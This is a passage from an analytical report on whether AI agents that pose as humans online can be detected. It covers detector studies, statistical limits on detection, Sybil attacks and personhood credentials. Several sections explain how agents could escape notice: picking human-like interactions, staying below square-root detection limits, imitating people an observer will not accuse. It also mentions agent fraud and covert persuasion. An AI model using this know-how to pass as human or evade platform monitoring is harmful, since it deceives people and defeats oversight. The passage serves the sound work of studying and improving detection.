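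Their own method scored 0.94, and 0.77 on the other new dataset, which contains older kinds of bot. The method has a language model summarise each account's posts by theme, mood, style and purpose, then trains a classifier to ignore anything that reveals which dataset an account came from. This is a sensible response to the shortcuts that Hays and colleagues found.

The score of 0.94 may be too high. According to Wang, Lin and colleagues, the human accounts in Fox8-23 come from four earlier datasets, and three of those were among the 13 that Qiao and colleagues used for training. Unless Qiao and colleagues removed the duplicates, some of the human accounts they tested their classifier on were also in its training data.

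Detectors trained on standard datasets also failed in a live experiment. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed five days of activity on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots that had learned from experience how to promote opinions. The detectors were right between 39 and 56 per cent of the time. Roughly half of the accounts in that comparison seem to have been bots, so the detectors did about as well as guessing.

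Reports from the participants were more informative. Bots made up 26 per cent of all accounts, but 47 per cent of those reported once, 63 per cent of those reported twice and 86 per cent of the seven reported four times. A single report therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, compared with 1.15 for a verdict in Yan and colleagues' ten-minute discussions. The participants had several days to watch accounts and could report only the ones that made them suspicious. However, 38 of the 80 bots were never reported. Combining the reports with retrained detectors worked better than either did alone.

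### Whether agents' text becomes easier to recognise

An account's writing can also change over time. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined Chirper.ai, a social network where every user is a language-model agent. The researchers collected 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024, and ran a commercial AI-text detector on 100 random posts from each day. The average score rose over the period, meaning that the agents' text became easier to detect.

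Hashemi and Macy suggest that the agents reinforced each other's style. This fits other results from the site, where the agents' posts became less like their creators' descriptions of them and agents that followed one another grew more alike. But the site may also have changed its models or instructions during the year, and a daily average can rise because newer agents write differently, even if no existing agent changes.

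If the explanation is right, it applies best to agents that mostly read each other. An agent that answers its owner's email mostly reads messages from people, so it may not drift in the same way. The study therefore offers little reason to expect ordinary delegated agents to become easier to recognise the longer they run.

### Why groups can be easier to find than individuals

Agents that share software, a model or an operator may also share a trait that looks ordinary in any one of them. In the FP-Agent study, no agent produced more than seven different browser fingerprints in 1,000 visits, while 56 students produced 57. This is partly because the researchers used only a few computers. But ChatGPT Agent and Manus run on their providers' machines, so a website might receive the same few fingerprints from many customers.

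Suppose one person in 100,000 on the imagined platform has a particular browser fingerprint. The platform would expect to see it on about 100 accounts, give or take about 10. If an operator adds one agent with that fingerprint, nobody could notice the rise to 101, but adding 100 agents would bring the total to 200, which is far too large an increase to be chance.

The platform would then have good evidence that a group of about 100 unusual accounts exists. It couldn't tell which of the 200 accounts are in the group, because half belong to ordinary people. But the chance that an agent runs any given account with that fingerprint would have risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2, and the platform could examine 200 accounts much more closely than 10 million.

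The same reasoning applies to whom accounts follow. On Chirper.ai, Hashemi and Macy found an unusually large number of agents with between 10 and 25 connections. Researchers have attributed similar excesses on human social networks to bots. A single account with 15 connections isn't suspicious, so the pattern is visible only in the network as a whole.

Agents' interests may also be less individual than people's. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tried to predict which Moltbook forums an agent would join next. Methods based on which forums tend to attract the same agents worked best, while several that tried to learn each agent's tastes did worse than recommending the most popular forums to everyone. Using the agents' self-descriptions did not help either. On human platforms, predictions usually get worse as people's interests change,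 but here they did not get worse with a longer gap between the training and test data. The study had no human users for direct comparison, and most agents had visited very few forums, which makes individual tastes hard to measure. At most, it suggests that a large population of agents might stand out because their interests vary little from one agent to another.

A group of accounts may share a fingerprint only because their unconnected owners use the same commercial product. With millions of people using delegated agents, such groups will be common and mostly harmless. Timing can be better evidence of a single operator, as with the four Moltbook accounts that repeatedly commented on the same posts within seconds of each other. But people also coordinate, as when volunteers paste the same campaign message or a class of students joins a forum on the same afternoon.

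Comparing accounts also creates many more chances for coincidental matches. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. If two unrelated accounts had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching in some respect, about 50,000 pairs would match. A platform therefore needs several independent similarities, or a match among many accounts at once, before it can treat accounts as a group.

Someone who receives a single email can't make these comparisons, and an operator who runs just one agent, as Yue did, leaves no group to find.

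## What changes when the agent chooses its interactions

Most published error rates for detectors come from tests in which researchers decided what the agents would do. In the FP-Agent study, all the agents had to book flights, shop and post in a forum. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, the agents that the classifiers always recognised worked through assigned forms and pages. An agent that makes first contact decides for itself whom to write to, about what and when, so a detector's accuracy in these tests may be a poor guide to how well it finds such agents.

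### The selection argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Observers see only the interactions that the agent takes part in, and the agent chooses them.
2. The agent resembles people more closely in some interactions than in others, and it can choose the ones where the resemblance is closest.
3. In a test, researchers assign the interactions, including some that the agent would not have chosen.

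If all three are true, accuracy measured on assigned tasks overstates accuracy in ordinary use.

Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of agents in long discussions but only 10 per cent in one-line confirmations, and flags 5 per cent of humans in either. In a trial with equal numbers of discussions and confirmations, the test flags 50 per cent of agents, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10. If an agent sends only confirmations, the test flags it 10 per cent of the time and the ratio is 2.

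The agent doesn't have to be hiding for this to happen. If its owner mostly needs appointments confirmed, it will mostly send confirmations.

An agent that chooses its interactions changes the conditions under which a detector's accuracy was measured. Research on AI-written essays shows how much accuracy can depend on the material. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) contrasts two studies. In the first, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. In the second, detectors built for the essays in one standardised examination separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. Schnell points out that both results can be right, because an accuracy figure describes a detector under particular conditions.

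### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true for someone who receives a single email. It is less true for a platform, which also has the account's sign-ins, browsing and unanswered messages, and false for a developer with full logs. Other people can also write to the agent first, though it may not answer.

An agent's choice of messages can be evidence that it is an agent. Suppose that 60 per cent of people's messages are short confirmations, while an agent sends nothing else. Each confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, which adds 0.51 to the log odds. After 23 linked messages, the total passes the 11.4 that an observer needs when one account in 10,000 is an agent. This calculation assumes that all people send the same mix of messages, but some, such as a dentist's receptionist, may also send only confirmations, which would weaken the evidence. Even so, an observer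 with an account's history can look for this pattern, unlike the recipient of a single message.

The second premise requires the agent to know how people look to the observer. An agent usually doesn't have the platform's records of how millions of people type, write and reply. The agents in Yan and colleagues' group discussions apparently overdid their casual tone, for example. In Zhang and colleagues' contest, the survey tests never caught one agent, whose builder knew those tests in full. Knowledge of the observer therefore seems to matter a great deal, and few agents that write to strangers are likely to have it.

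The agent's goal also limits its choices. An agent changing a railway ticket must use the railway's website, even if it looks nothing like a person there. An agent that defrauds people must at some point ask for money or information.

Most current agents show no sign of choosing their interactions to avoid detection, although the known cases are a biased sample. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, summarises earlier findings that automated accounts often leave recognisable patterns in their timing, language and connections even when each message looks plausible. The regular posting that Li measured on Moltbook is one example.

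An agent's choices can make it easier to find. Several agents emailed researchers who study AI consciousness, who were among the people most likely to notice and publicise an email from an AI. A test that assigns tasks leaves out such choices, so it could understate how easily observers find these agents.

La Gatta and colleagues' experimental social network is the nearest thing to a direct test. Detectors there did about as well as guessing against bots that had learned from experience. But the detectors also faced an unfamiliar site and unfamiliar accounts, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from the bots' choices. The selection argument is a good reason not to rely on accuracy measured on assigned tasks, but how much that accuracy overstates detectors' performance, and for which agents, still has to be measured.

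### What a single interaction can reveal

Whatever an agent chooses to do, mathematics limits what any test can learn from the result. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the behaviour of agents and that of humans. If A(x) is the probability that an agent's interaction looks like x, and H(x) is the same probability for a human, then

TV = ½ × the sum over all x of |A(x) − H(x)|

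Here is an invented example in which the observer knows only how quickly a reply arrived:

| Reply arrives | Agents | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a minute | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Within an hour | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Later | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 60 percentage points, and TV is half of that, or 0.3. This is also the largest possible gap between a test's hit rate and its false positive rate. A test reaches it by flagging every reply sent within a minute, which catches 50 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 20 per cent of humans. TV ranges from 0, where agents and humans behave identically and no test beats guessing, to 1, where they never behave alike and a perfect test exists.

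Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this fact to limit AUC, which equals the area under the curve that plots a test's hit rate against its false positive rate. Because the hit rate can never exceed the false positive rate plus TV, that area has a ceiling:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The AUC ceiling is about 0.60 at a TV of 0.1, 0.76 at 0.3, and 0.88 at 0.5. Some pairs of distributions don't reach their ceiling, such as the example above, where the best possible AUC is 0.67.

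Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better language models would lower TV and make reliable detection harder. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and calls detection "a transient phenomenon" that lasts only until models approximate human writing closely enough. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that TV is falling towards zero.

TV between real texts is very hard to estimate because there are too many possible texts to count how often each occurs. Sadasivan and colleagues instead sorted the units of text that a model uses into five groups and compared sequences of groups. By this measure, larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human text than smaller ones. But merging different words into one group can hide differences between the texts, so the true TV may be much larger. GPT-2 is also an old model that only continued text, whereas developers train current models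 to be helpful, which doesn't necessarily make them write like an average person.

The formula also gives the minimum TV for a given AUC. Yan and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.983, so TV was at least about 0.82 for the conversations they studied. Models in 2026 were therefore still very different from people in that setting, even when told to pass as human. But the researchers had arranged those conversations, and TV could be much smaller for one-line messages that an agent chose to send.

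### Whether more evidence restores detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an observer often has many texts from one source, such as the posts of a Twitter account. Even if TV is small for one post, TV for the collection grows towards 1 as posts are added, so detection is possible unless the two distributions are identical. The number of posts required is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the value for one post.

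For example, suppose a trait appears in 55 per cent of an agent's posts and 45 per cent of a human's, so TV is 0.1. An observer who counts the trait needs about 270 independent posts for an AUC of 0.99. If the figures are 52.5 and 47.5 per cent, TV is half as large and the observer needs about 1,080 posts.

Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple detector's AUC from 0.73 to 0.97 by giving it two texts from the same source instead of one. The machine texts came from GPT-2, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but a second text should help in general. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves a related upper bound on AUC that rises towards 1 as texts get longer, so longer texts allow better detection but don't guarantee it.

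Sadasivan and colleagues' limit concerns a single observation and Chakraborty and colleagues' reply concerns a growing collection, so the two are compatible. The reply requires that the observer know all the texts come from one source and that the texts be reasonably independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also extended their result to texts that depend on one another, such as several sentences on one topic, and found that detection then requires more texts.

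A survey of the debate, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), points out that an observer can prompt a chatbot repeatedly but can't obtain more samples of a student's finished essay. An agent that writes once to each of 300 strangers leaves each recipient with a single sample, like a teacher with one essay. Only someone who can link the messages, such as the email provider, has many samples to analyze.

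Later work has dealt with a simplification that both sides made. They compared one distribution of human behaviour with one distribution of AI behaviour, but people differ. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, asks what happens if some people happen to write much as an AI does. For a test that sees one text from each person, the average false positive rate must satisfy

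false positive rate ≥ share of such people × (hit rate − their TV from the AI)

If the writing of 10 per cent of students is within a total variation (TV) distance of 0.05 from AI text, a test that catches 80 per cent of AI texts must wrongly flag at least 7.5 per cent of all students. On the imagined platform of 10 million accounts, if 1 per cent of people were that close to agents, a test that catches 80 per cent of agents would wrongly flag at least 75,000 people.

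Garland also considers a rule that caps the false positive rate for each individual. If the cap is 1 per cent and the person most like the AI is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from it, no test can catch more than 6 per cent of AI texts. An agent can escape such a test by resembling some real people whom the observer is unwilling to accuse, even if it doesn't resemble people in general.

These percentages are illustrations, as Garland acknowledges, because nobody has measured how many people are this close to an AI. Garland supports them partly with the 61.3 per cent false positive rate that Schnell also cites, but poor detectors can confuse texts that a better one would separate, as the near-perfect results on examination essays suggest. Garland's formula is therefore better evidence that a trade-off exists than that it is severe.

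Observers can sometimes avoid the limit by collecting a different kind of evidence. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposes that an AI developer store what its models write and search the store for a match. Sadasivan and colleagues' impossibility result concerns the text alone, while the developer also has a record, so the paper overstates the conflict when it says its proposal directly contradicts that result. A match can still mislead, because the store will contain a person's own words if someone has asked the model to rephrase them.

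Asking questions also changes the evidence. Schnell shows that an observer who can choose each question in light of earlier answers can do at least as well as one with a fixed list, and sometimes much better. In his analysis, the observer makes all the choices. When an agent makes first contact, it chooses the setting and the observer chooses the questions, so the resulting TV depends on both of them.

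### The square-root limit for unlinked interactions

An observer who can't link interactions may still try to learn whether any agents are present. Suppose the imagined platform has 100 million interactions, and 1,000 agents contribute one each. Account histories can't help find these agents, because each acts only once. The observer can only test whether the interactions as a whole differ slightly from what people alone would produce.

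The answer depends on a quantity called χ² (chi-squared), which measures how far agents' behaviour departs from humans':

χ² = the sum over all x of (A(x) − H(x))² ÷ H(x)

A difference counts for more when it involves something people rarely do, because the formula divides by H(x). For example, χ² is exactly 1 for a trait that appears in every agent interaction and half of human ones, and about 1 for a trait that appears in 11 per cent of agent interactions and 1 per cent of human ones. In the reply-time example, χ² is about 0.58.

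Let n be the number of interactions and ε the share that comes from agents. The limit follows in four steps:

1. If agents are present, an interaction picked at random follows H with probability 1 − ε and A with probability ε. This mixture differs from H by only ε(A − H). Squaring the difference, as the formula does, gives the mixture a χ² of ε²χ².
2. The average evidence from one interaction is its relative entropy, meaning the amount it adds on average to the log odds that agents are present, if they are. *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (2016) sets out the standard result that relative entropy is never larger than χ². One interaction therefore adds at most ε²χ².
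3. Evidence from independent interactions adds up, so n of them contribute at most nε²χ².
4. Pinsker's inequality, which *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) states, says that TV² is at most half the relative entropy. The TV between a platform with agents and one without is therefore at most √(nε²χ²/2).

With 100 million interactions, 1,000 of them from agents, ε is 1 in 100,000. If χ² is 1, the total evidence is at most 0.01 and TV is at most 0.07. No test for the presence of agents can then have a hit rate more than about 7 percentage points above its false positive rate. For example, a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate would detect agents on at most about 12 per cent of platforms like this one.

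Counting the cases directly leads to the same conclusion. If half of human interactions have the trait, the observer expects 50 million cases, give or take about 5,000 from random variation. All 1,000 agent interactions have the trait, but 500 of the human interactions they replace would have had it too, so the net increase is only 500 cases, a tenth of the random variation.

Expressed as a number of agent interactions, the limit on the evidence is

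(number of agent interactions)² × χ² ÷ n

When χ² is 1, this stays below 1 until the number of agent interactions reaches √n, which is 10,000 on this platform. If the platform had 100 times as much traffic, 10 times as many agent interactions could go unnoticed, but their share of the total would be a tenth as large.

Linking interactions to the same account makes an agent much easier to detect. If the 1,000 agent interactions all came from one account and all had a trait that people show half the time, the first 40 would be enough, because the chance of a person showing the trait in all 40 is less than one in a trillion.

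The same calculation applies when a person and an agent share an account. If the agent writes one message in ten, each message adds at most 0.01χ² on average to the evidence of an agent. The observer may therefore need about 100 times as many messages as for an account that the agent runs alone.

The derivation assumes that the observer knows exactly how people behave. If the observer's estimate of how often people show the trait is off by 0.01 percentage points, the error amounts to 10,000 cases, 20 times as many as the agents add. Collecting more data would not help, because the error and the agents' contribution both grow in proportion to the data.

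Engineers call this problem a signal-to-noise wall. If the strength of the noise is uncertain, signals below a certain strength can't be reliably detected, no matter how many measurements are averaged. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the idea to brain-computer interfaces, which must pick out a person's deliberate brain signals from electrical noise. An observer of a large platform may reach a similar limit long before running out of interactions to analyze.

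### A trait that people never show

The square-root limit depends on agents doing only what people also do. Suppose that 1 per cent of agent interactions show a trait that no human interaction ever does, and that the rest are exactly like human ones. TV for a single interaction is then only 0.01, and the ceiling on AUC is about 0.51. But the trait should appear about ten times in the 1,000 agent interactions, and even one appearance proves that an agent is present. The chance that it never appears is about 1 in 23,000.

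The square-root limit doesn't apply here because humans never show the trait, so H(x) is zero there and χ² is infinite. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) treats this as a special case in which the best test is trivial. The observer reports agents as soon as it sees one observation that no human could produce.

The trait also identifies the interactions in which it appears, but that still leaves about 990 of the 1,000 unidentified.

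People must almost never show the trait. If they showed it once in a million interactions, the observer would expect about 100 human cases among 100 million interactions, give or take 10, and the ten from agents would be hard to notice. To confirm that people show it less than once in 100 million interactions, the observer would need about 300 million known human interactions with no cases. Even a trait that seems impossible for a human, such as sending part of an agent's private instructions, could appear if a person pasted them in as a joke.

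### Rare and weak signals

Agents between these extremes behave noticeably differently from most people, though some people behave the same way. Donoho and Jin (2004) studied the general form of this problem in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. One of their examples was the early stage of a bioweapon attack, when a few places have slightly raised rates of a symptom but none has enough cases to be conclusive.

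They assumed that each observation has a score. Ordinary scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a small share ε follows the same curve moved up by an amount μ. They wrote the share as ε = n^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2r ln n), so that β measures how rare the signals are and r how strong. For very large n, a test can reliably show that signals are present if r exceeds a boundary, and no test can if r is below it:

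- r = β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾;
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between ¾ and 1.

Donoho and Jin's test, higher criticism, takes its name from a story by the statistician John Tukey. In the story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many thresholds and uses the one where the excess over chance is largest. Donoho and Jin proved that it succeeds everywhere above the boundary, even when the rarity and strength of the signals are unknown.

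For weak signals, the best threshold is about 2μ, twice the signals' average score. Few signals score that high, but ordinary observations become rare even faster as the score rises.

One of Donoho and Jin's simulations used a million scores, of which 1,000 were signals shifted by about 2.04 standard deviations. On those assumptions, about 233 ordinary scores exceed a threshold of 3.5 by chance, give or take 15, and so do about 72 signals. Those 72 extra scores are nearly five times the random variation, so signals are clearly present. But three-quarters of the scores above the threshold are ordinary, and about 928 of the 1,000 signals are below it. Donoho and Jin describe a region of such cases, where an observer can tell that signals are present but can't tell which scores are signals.

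The table applies the same model to the platform with 100 million interactions, 1,000 of them from agents. The threshold is five standard deviations above the human average.

| Gap between average agent and human scores | Agents above the threshold | Humans above the threshold | What the observer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 | 29 | Nothing |
| 3 standard deviations | 23 | 29 | Agents are present, but each flag is more likely wrong than right |
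| 4 standard deviations | 159 | 29 | Agents are present, and most flags are right |

Chance would change the human count by only about 5, so an extra 23 is a clear sign that agents are present. A gap of three standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.983, the figure for Yan and colleagues' classifier. If a classifier that good worked on every interaction, it could show that agents were present even if they accounted for only 1,000 of 100 million interactions, though it would miss nearly all of those 1,000.

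Donoho and Jin's formula puts the boundary for this platform at 2.15 standard deviations, but the formula is exact only as the sample size n becomes infinite. They warn that a test may need an enormous sample to detect signals close to the boundary. With 100 million interactions, a gap of 2.15 standard deviations would be too small to detect at any threshold.

The largest uncertainty is again human behaviour. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes that higher criticism requires no knowledge of the signals but assumes that the distribution of everything else is known. If 52 human interactions in 100 million scored above the threshold, instead of the 29 the bell curve predicts, the observer would report agents where there were none.

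A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), describes tests that assume only that ordinary scores are symmetrical, so the number of unusually low scores can be used to estimate how many high ones to expect. Human scores on an agent detector may not be symmetrical. A platform also measures many traits at once, and *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that higher criticism may not be the best test in that case.

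### What a failed search shows

If these tests find nothing, the observer has learned something, but often very little. Suppose an observer thinks it 50 per cent likely that agents are present, and runs a search that would find them 20 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The search finds nothing. The probability that agents are present is now

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

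so it has fallen only from 50 to 44 per cent. A search with a 90 per cent chance of success would have lowered it to 9 per cent. At the square-root limit, with a hit rate of 12 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, finding nothing lowers it to 48 per cent.

If a platform announces that it "found no evidence" of agents, the result is hard to interpret without the search's hit rate, meaning the share of agents it would detect. A hit rate measured on agents doing assigned tasks may be too high for agents that choose their interactions, which would make the announcement sound more reassuring than it should.

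Repeating a weak search helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. Five independent searches like the first would lower the probability to about 25 per cent, but running the same detector five times on the same messages would leave it at 44 per cent.

A search that finds no agents can also put an upper limit on how many there are. If each agent independently has a 20 per cent chance of being found, the chance of missing all of them is below 5 per cent when there are 14 or more. But agents that share a model may also share whatever makes them hard to find, so the search might miss all of them as easily as one.

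People who believe in hidden agents may be tempted to treat a failed search as a sign of how well the agents hide. There is a small amount of truth in this. Suppose the observer starts with three possibilities:

| Possibility | Before the search | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 50% | 65% |
| Agents that the search would find 90% of the time | 25% | 3% |
| Agents that the search can never find | 25% | 32% |

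Undetectable agents have become more probable because the search has nearly ruled out detectable ones, but the total probability that agents are present has fallen from 50 to 35 per cent. If a search is more likely to raise an alarm when agents are present than when they are absent, the lack of an alarm always makes their presence less probable.

### Whether achieving more means leaving more evidence

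It seems that agents can stay unnoticed only by doing very little. Researchers have proved something like this for radio. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) considers a sender who wants to hide from an eavesdropper that they are transmitting at all. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states the resulting square-root law, which is that the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a channel. A sender who uses the channel four times as long can therefore hide only twice as much information.

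The law also helps the observer. *Fundamental Scaling Laws of Covert Communication in the Presence of Block Fading* (2024) shows that, on a channel whose strength varies, an observer can reliably detect a transmission whose average power exceeds a level proportional to 1/√n.

The limit for unlinked interactions has the same form. Doubling the number of agent interactions quadruples the upper limit on the evidence that agents are present. If every interaction achieved about the same amount and differed from human behaviour to the same degree, agents could not achieve much more in total without becoming easier to notice.

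Neither condition has to hold. An agent may send a thousand messages and achieve nothing, or it might change a company's decision or empty a bank account with one message to the right person. The radio law applies to bits, and no comparable law relates the consequences of an agent's actions to the evidence those actions leave.

An agent might also achieve more without behaving less like a person. A radio sender has to add power to the channel, which the observer can measure, but nothing shows that an agent must add anything comparable. If its messages had exactly the same distribution as people's, χ² would be zero, and sending more of them would not make the agent easier to detect. Real agents probably don't match people that closely in everything they do, but they may in the few kinds of interaction that a particular goal requires.

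The consequences of an agent's actions can also expose it when its behaviour doesn't. Someone who loses money may complain, and the maintainer in the AISI incident examined the malicious code. Exposure is more likely when the effect is harmful and obvious. Persuasion, like that of the Zurich accounts on Reddit, may give nobody a reason to complain.

Finally, a radio observer may be able to measure the background noise while nobody is transmitting, but a platform can't switch off all the agents to see how people behave without them. People's behaviour also changes as more of them write with chatbots. Without a group of accounts it knows are human, a platform can't tell how much of a change in its traffic comes from agents.

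## Proving who is human and which agents are authorised

An observer can ask for proof instead of inferring from behaviour whether an account belongs to an agent. People can prove that they are real and don't already have an account, and agents can prove who runs them. Either way, the observer has to trust somebody to check the proof, for reasons computer scientists understood long before language models.

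### Why a network needs a trusted authority

In a Sybil attack, one party uses multiple identities to pose as many parties. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a large open network can't prevent this without a trusted authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about its members' resources.

Douceur was writing about computers that store one another's files, but the argument also applies to accounts on a platform. A member of the network sees a newcomer only as a series of messages. With no authority to ask, the member can either test the newcomer or rely on other members to vouch for it. Douceur found two weaknesses in each method:

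1. The weakest honest member has to be able to pass the test. An attacker with ρ times that member's resources can therefore pass it under at least ρ names.
2. The member has to test all newcomers at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can pass under one name, then reuse the same resources under the next, without limit.
3. If members accept anyone whom *q* existing members vouch for, attackers who already hold *q* identities can vouch for as many invented ones as they like.
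4. If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can divide them into groups of *q* and pass each group's test under a different name. Among 10,000 honest members with *q* set at 10, that produces 1,000 identities.

One test Douceur describes is a mathematical puzzle that a computer can solve only by trial and error. If an old phone needs a minute to solve one puzzle, a server 1,000 times as powerful can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute. The network is safe only if all members have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and the number of members who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur concluded that no large system could meet these conditions.

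A CAPTCHA is a similar test in which the scarce resource is a person's attention. One person can pass it under a hundred names in a day, and an operator whose agents can pass it doesn't need a person.

Many systems implicitly depend on an authority. A website that asks for a phone number, for example, relies on phone companies not to give one customer thousands of them. Douceur warned that an unrelated change can undermine this kind of reliance, and virtual phone numbers have since undermined this one.

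An authority must make sure that nobody enrols twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### How personhood credentials work

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, ideally without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe what such a scheme requires. Any trusted organisation could issue the credentials, and they need not involve biometrics. In outline, a scheme works like this:

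1. **Enrolment.** A person gives the issuer evidence that depends on a physical check at some point, such as a passport. The issuer confirms that this person doesn't already hold one of its credentials, then sends one to their phone.
2. **Use.** When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the website that the phone holds a valid credential without showing the credential itself.
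3. **Limits.** The phone also gives the website a pseudonym, which is always the same for that website and different for every other. In a common design, the phone calculates it from the website's name and a secret number in the credential. If the person applies for a second account, the same pseudonym appears and the website can refuse.
4. **Renewal.** The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm their identity again, which makes stolen and sold credentials less useful.

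Two websites that compare records can't tell that they share a visitor, because the pseudonyms differ. Adler and colleagues require this to hold even if the websites and the issuer pool their data.

The scheme assumes that AI systems can't pass as people offline and can't break modern cryptography. The second assumption depends on certain mathematical problems remaining hard to solve. If a person or an AI found an efficient way to solve them, attackers could forge credentials in bulk, so issuers need to be able to replace their cryptography quickly.

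Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, but several issuers can operate at once. Suppose the imagined platform accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential. An operator who wants to run 1,000 agents can open five accounts with their own credentials. For the other 995, they would need the credentials of at least 199 other people. The platform still couldn't tell which accounts belong to agents, but running large numbers of agents would be much harder.

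### World ID in late 2026

The best-known scheme is World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company and chairs it. To get the full credential, a person must have their irises scanned by a device called an Orb.

The World Foundation (2026), the non-profit that oversees the system, reports that more than 39 million people had joined by July 2026, but Orbs had verified only a little over 18 million of them. A counter on the Tools for Humanity website shows 18,038,855 "unique humans". Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found a similar gap in April 2025, when 12.35 million of some 26 million holders had completed a scan.

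Eighteen million is about one in 450 people worldwide. In North America the number was roughly 1.1 million in early 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). About nine times as many people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts within six weeks of its launch.

World offers weaker proofs to people who have not visited an Orb. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick check on a phone, and "Proof of Attributes" confirms details such as age from a government document. Only "Proof of Human", which needs the Orb, is meant to show that someone is a unique person. A website that accepts the phone check instead therefore lacks the protection against Sybil attacks that Adler and colleagues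 describe.

Several well-known companies have begun to use or test World ID. Axios reports that Tinder is extending a Japanese trial to the United States, so that users can verify that a real person is behind a profile. But most people still have few occasions to use a credential, and many have no Orb nearby.

Besides World, Adler and colleagues mention British Columbia's Person Credential and the European Union's planned digital wallets, which build on government documents instead of iris scans.

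### Objections to personhood credentials

**Privacy.** Regulators have repeatedly objected to World's collection of iris data. Fortune (2025) reported bans in Spain and Hong Kong and investigations in Germany and Argentina. In November 2025, Thailand's data protection authorities ordered World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and suspend operations there, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*.

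The company told Fortune that it stores no personal information or biometric data, and that the verification data stays on the user's phone. This explanation is incomplete, because to reject someone who tries to enrol twice, an issuer must compare the new scan with something derived from the first, which can't exist only on the first phone. The issuer may be able to keep that information in a form that reveals very little, but the scheme's privacy then depends on how well it does so. Altman replied to critics that people need time to become comfortable with new technology, according to the IAPP (2025), a professional association for privacy specialists, which may be true but doesn't answer a regulator's question about what the company keeps.

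Credentials that use passports avoid the iris problem but still carry privacy risks. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that websites can still track people through their browsers, and that a dishonest website could trick users into uploading identity documents by pretending their credential needs renewing.

If websites require a credential, people who can't get one lose access. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that a well-designed scheme could be easier to join than existing identity systems, and that websites could require credentials only for extra features. They also argue that the alternative may be worse, since websites that can't recognise people may distrust all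 strangers or demand government identification from everyone. This is a good argument for a private option, but that option helps excluded people only if websites also allow access without a credential.

Credentials concentrate power in their issuers, who can decide who gets one and which websites may use them. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents, and a platform could use them to make bans permanent, even those made under unfair rules. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* calls proof of personhood "constitutional infrastructure" because it affects who can speak, trade and be trusted online.

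Adler and colleagues, whose lead authors include people at OpenAI and Microsoft, recommend several issuers, along with audits and public oversight. The World Foundation wants to hand its system over to a decentralised network, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*. Having several issuers reduces the power of each but also weakens the limit on accounts. If the imagined platform accepted 20 issuers instead of five, one person could hold 20 accounts. Adler and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise as long as the number stays small.

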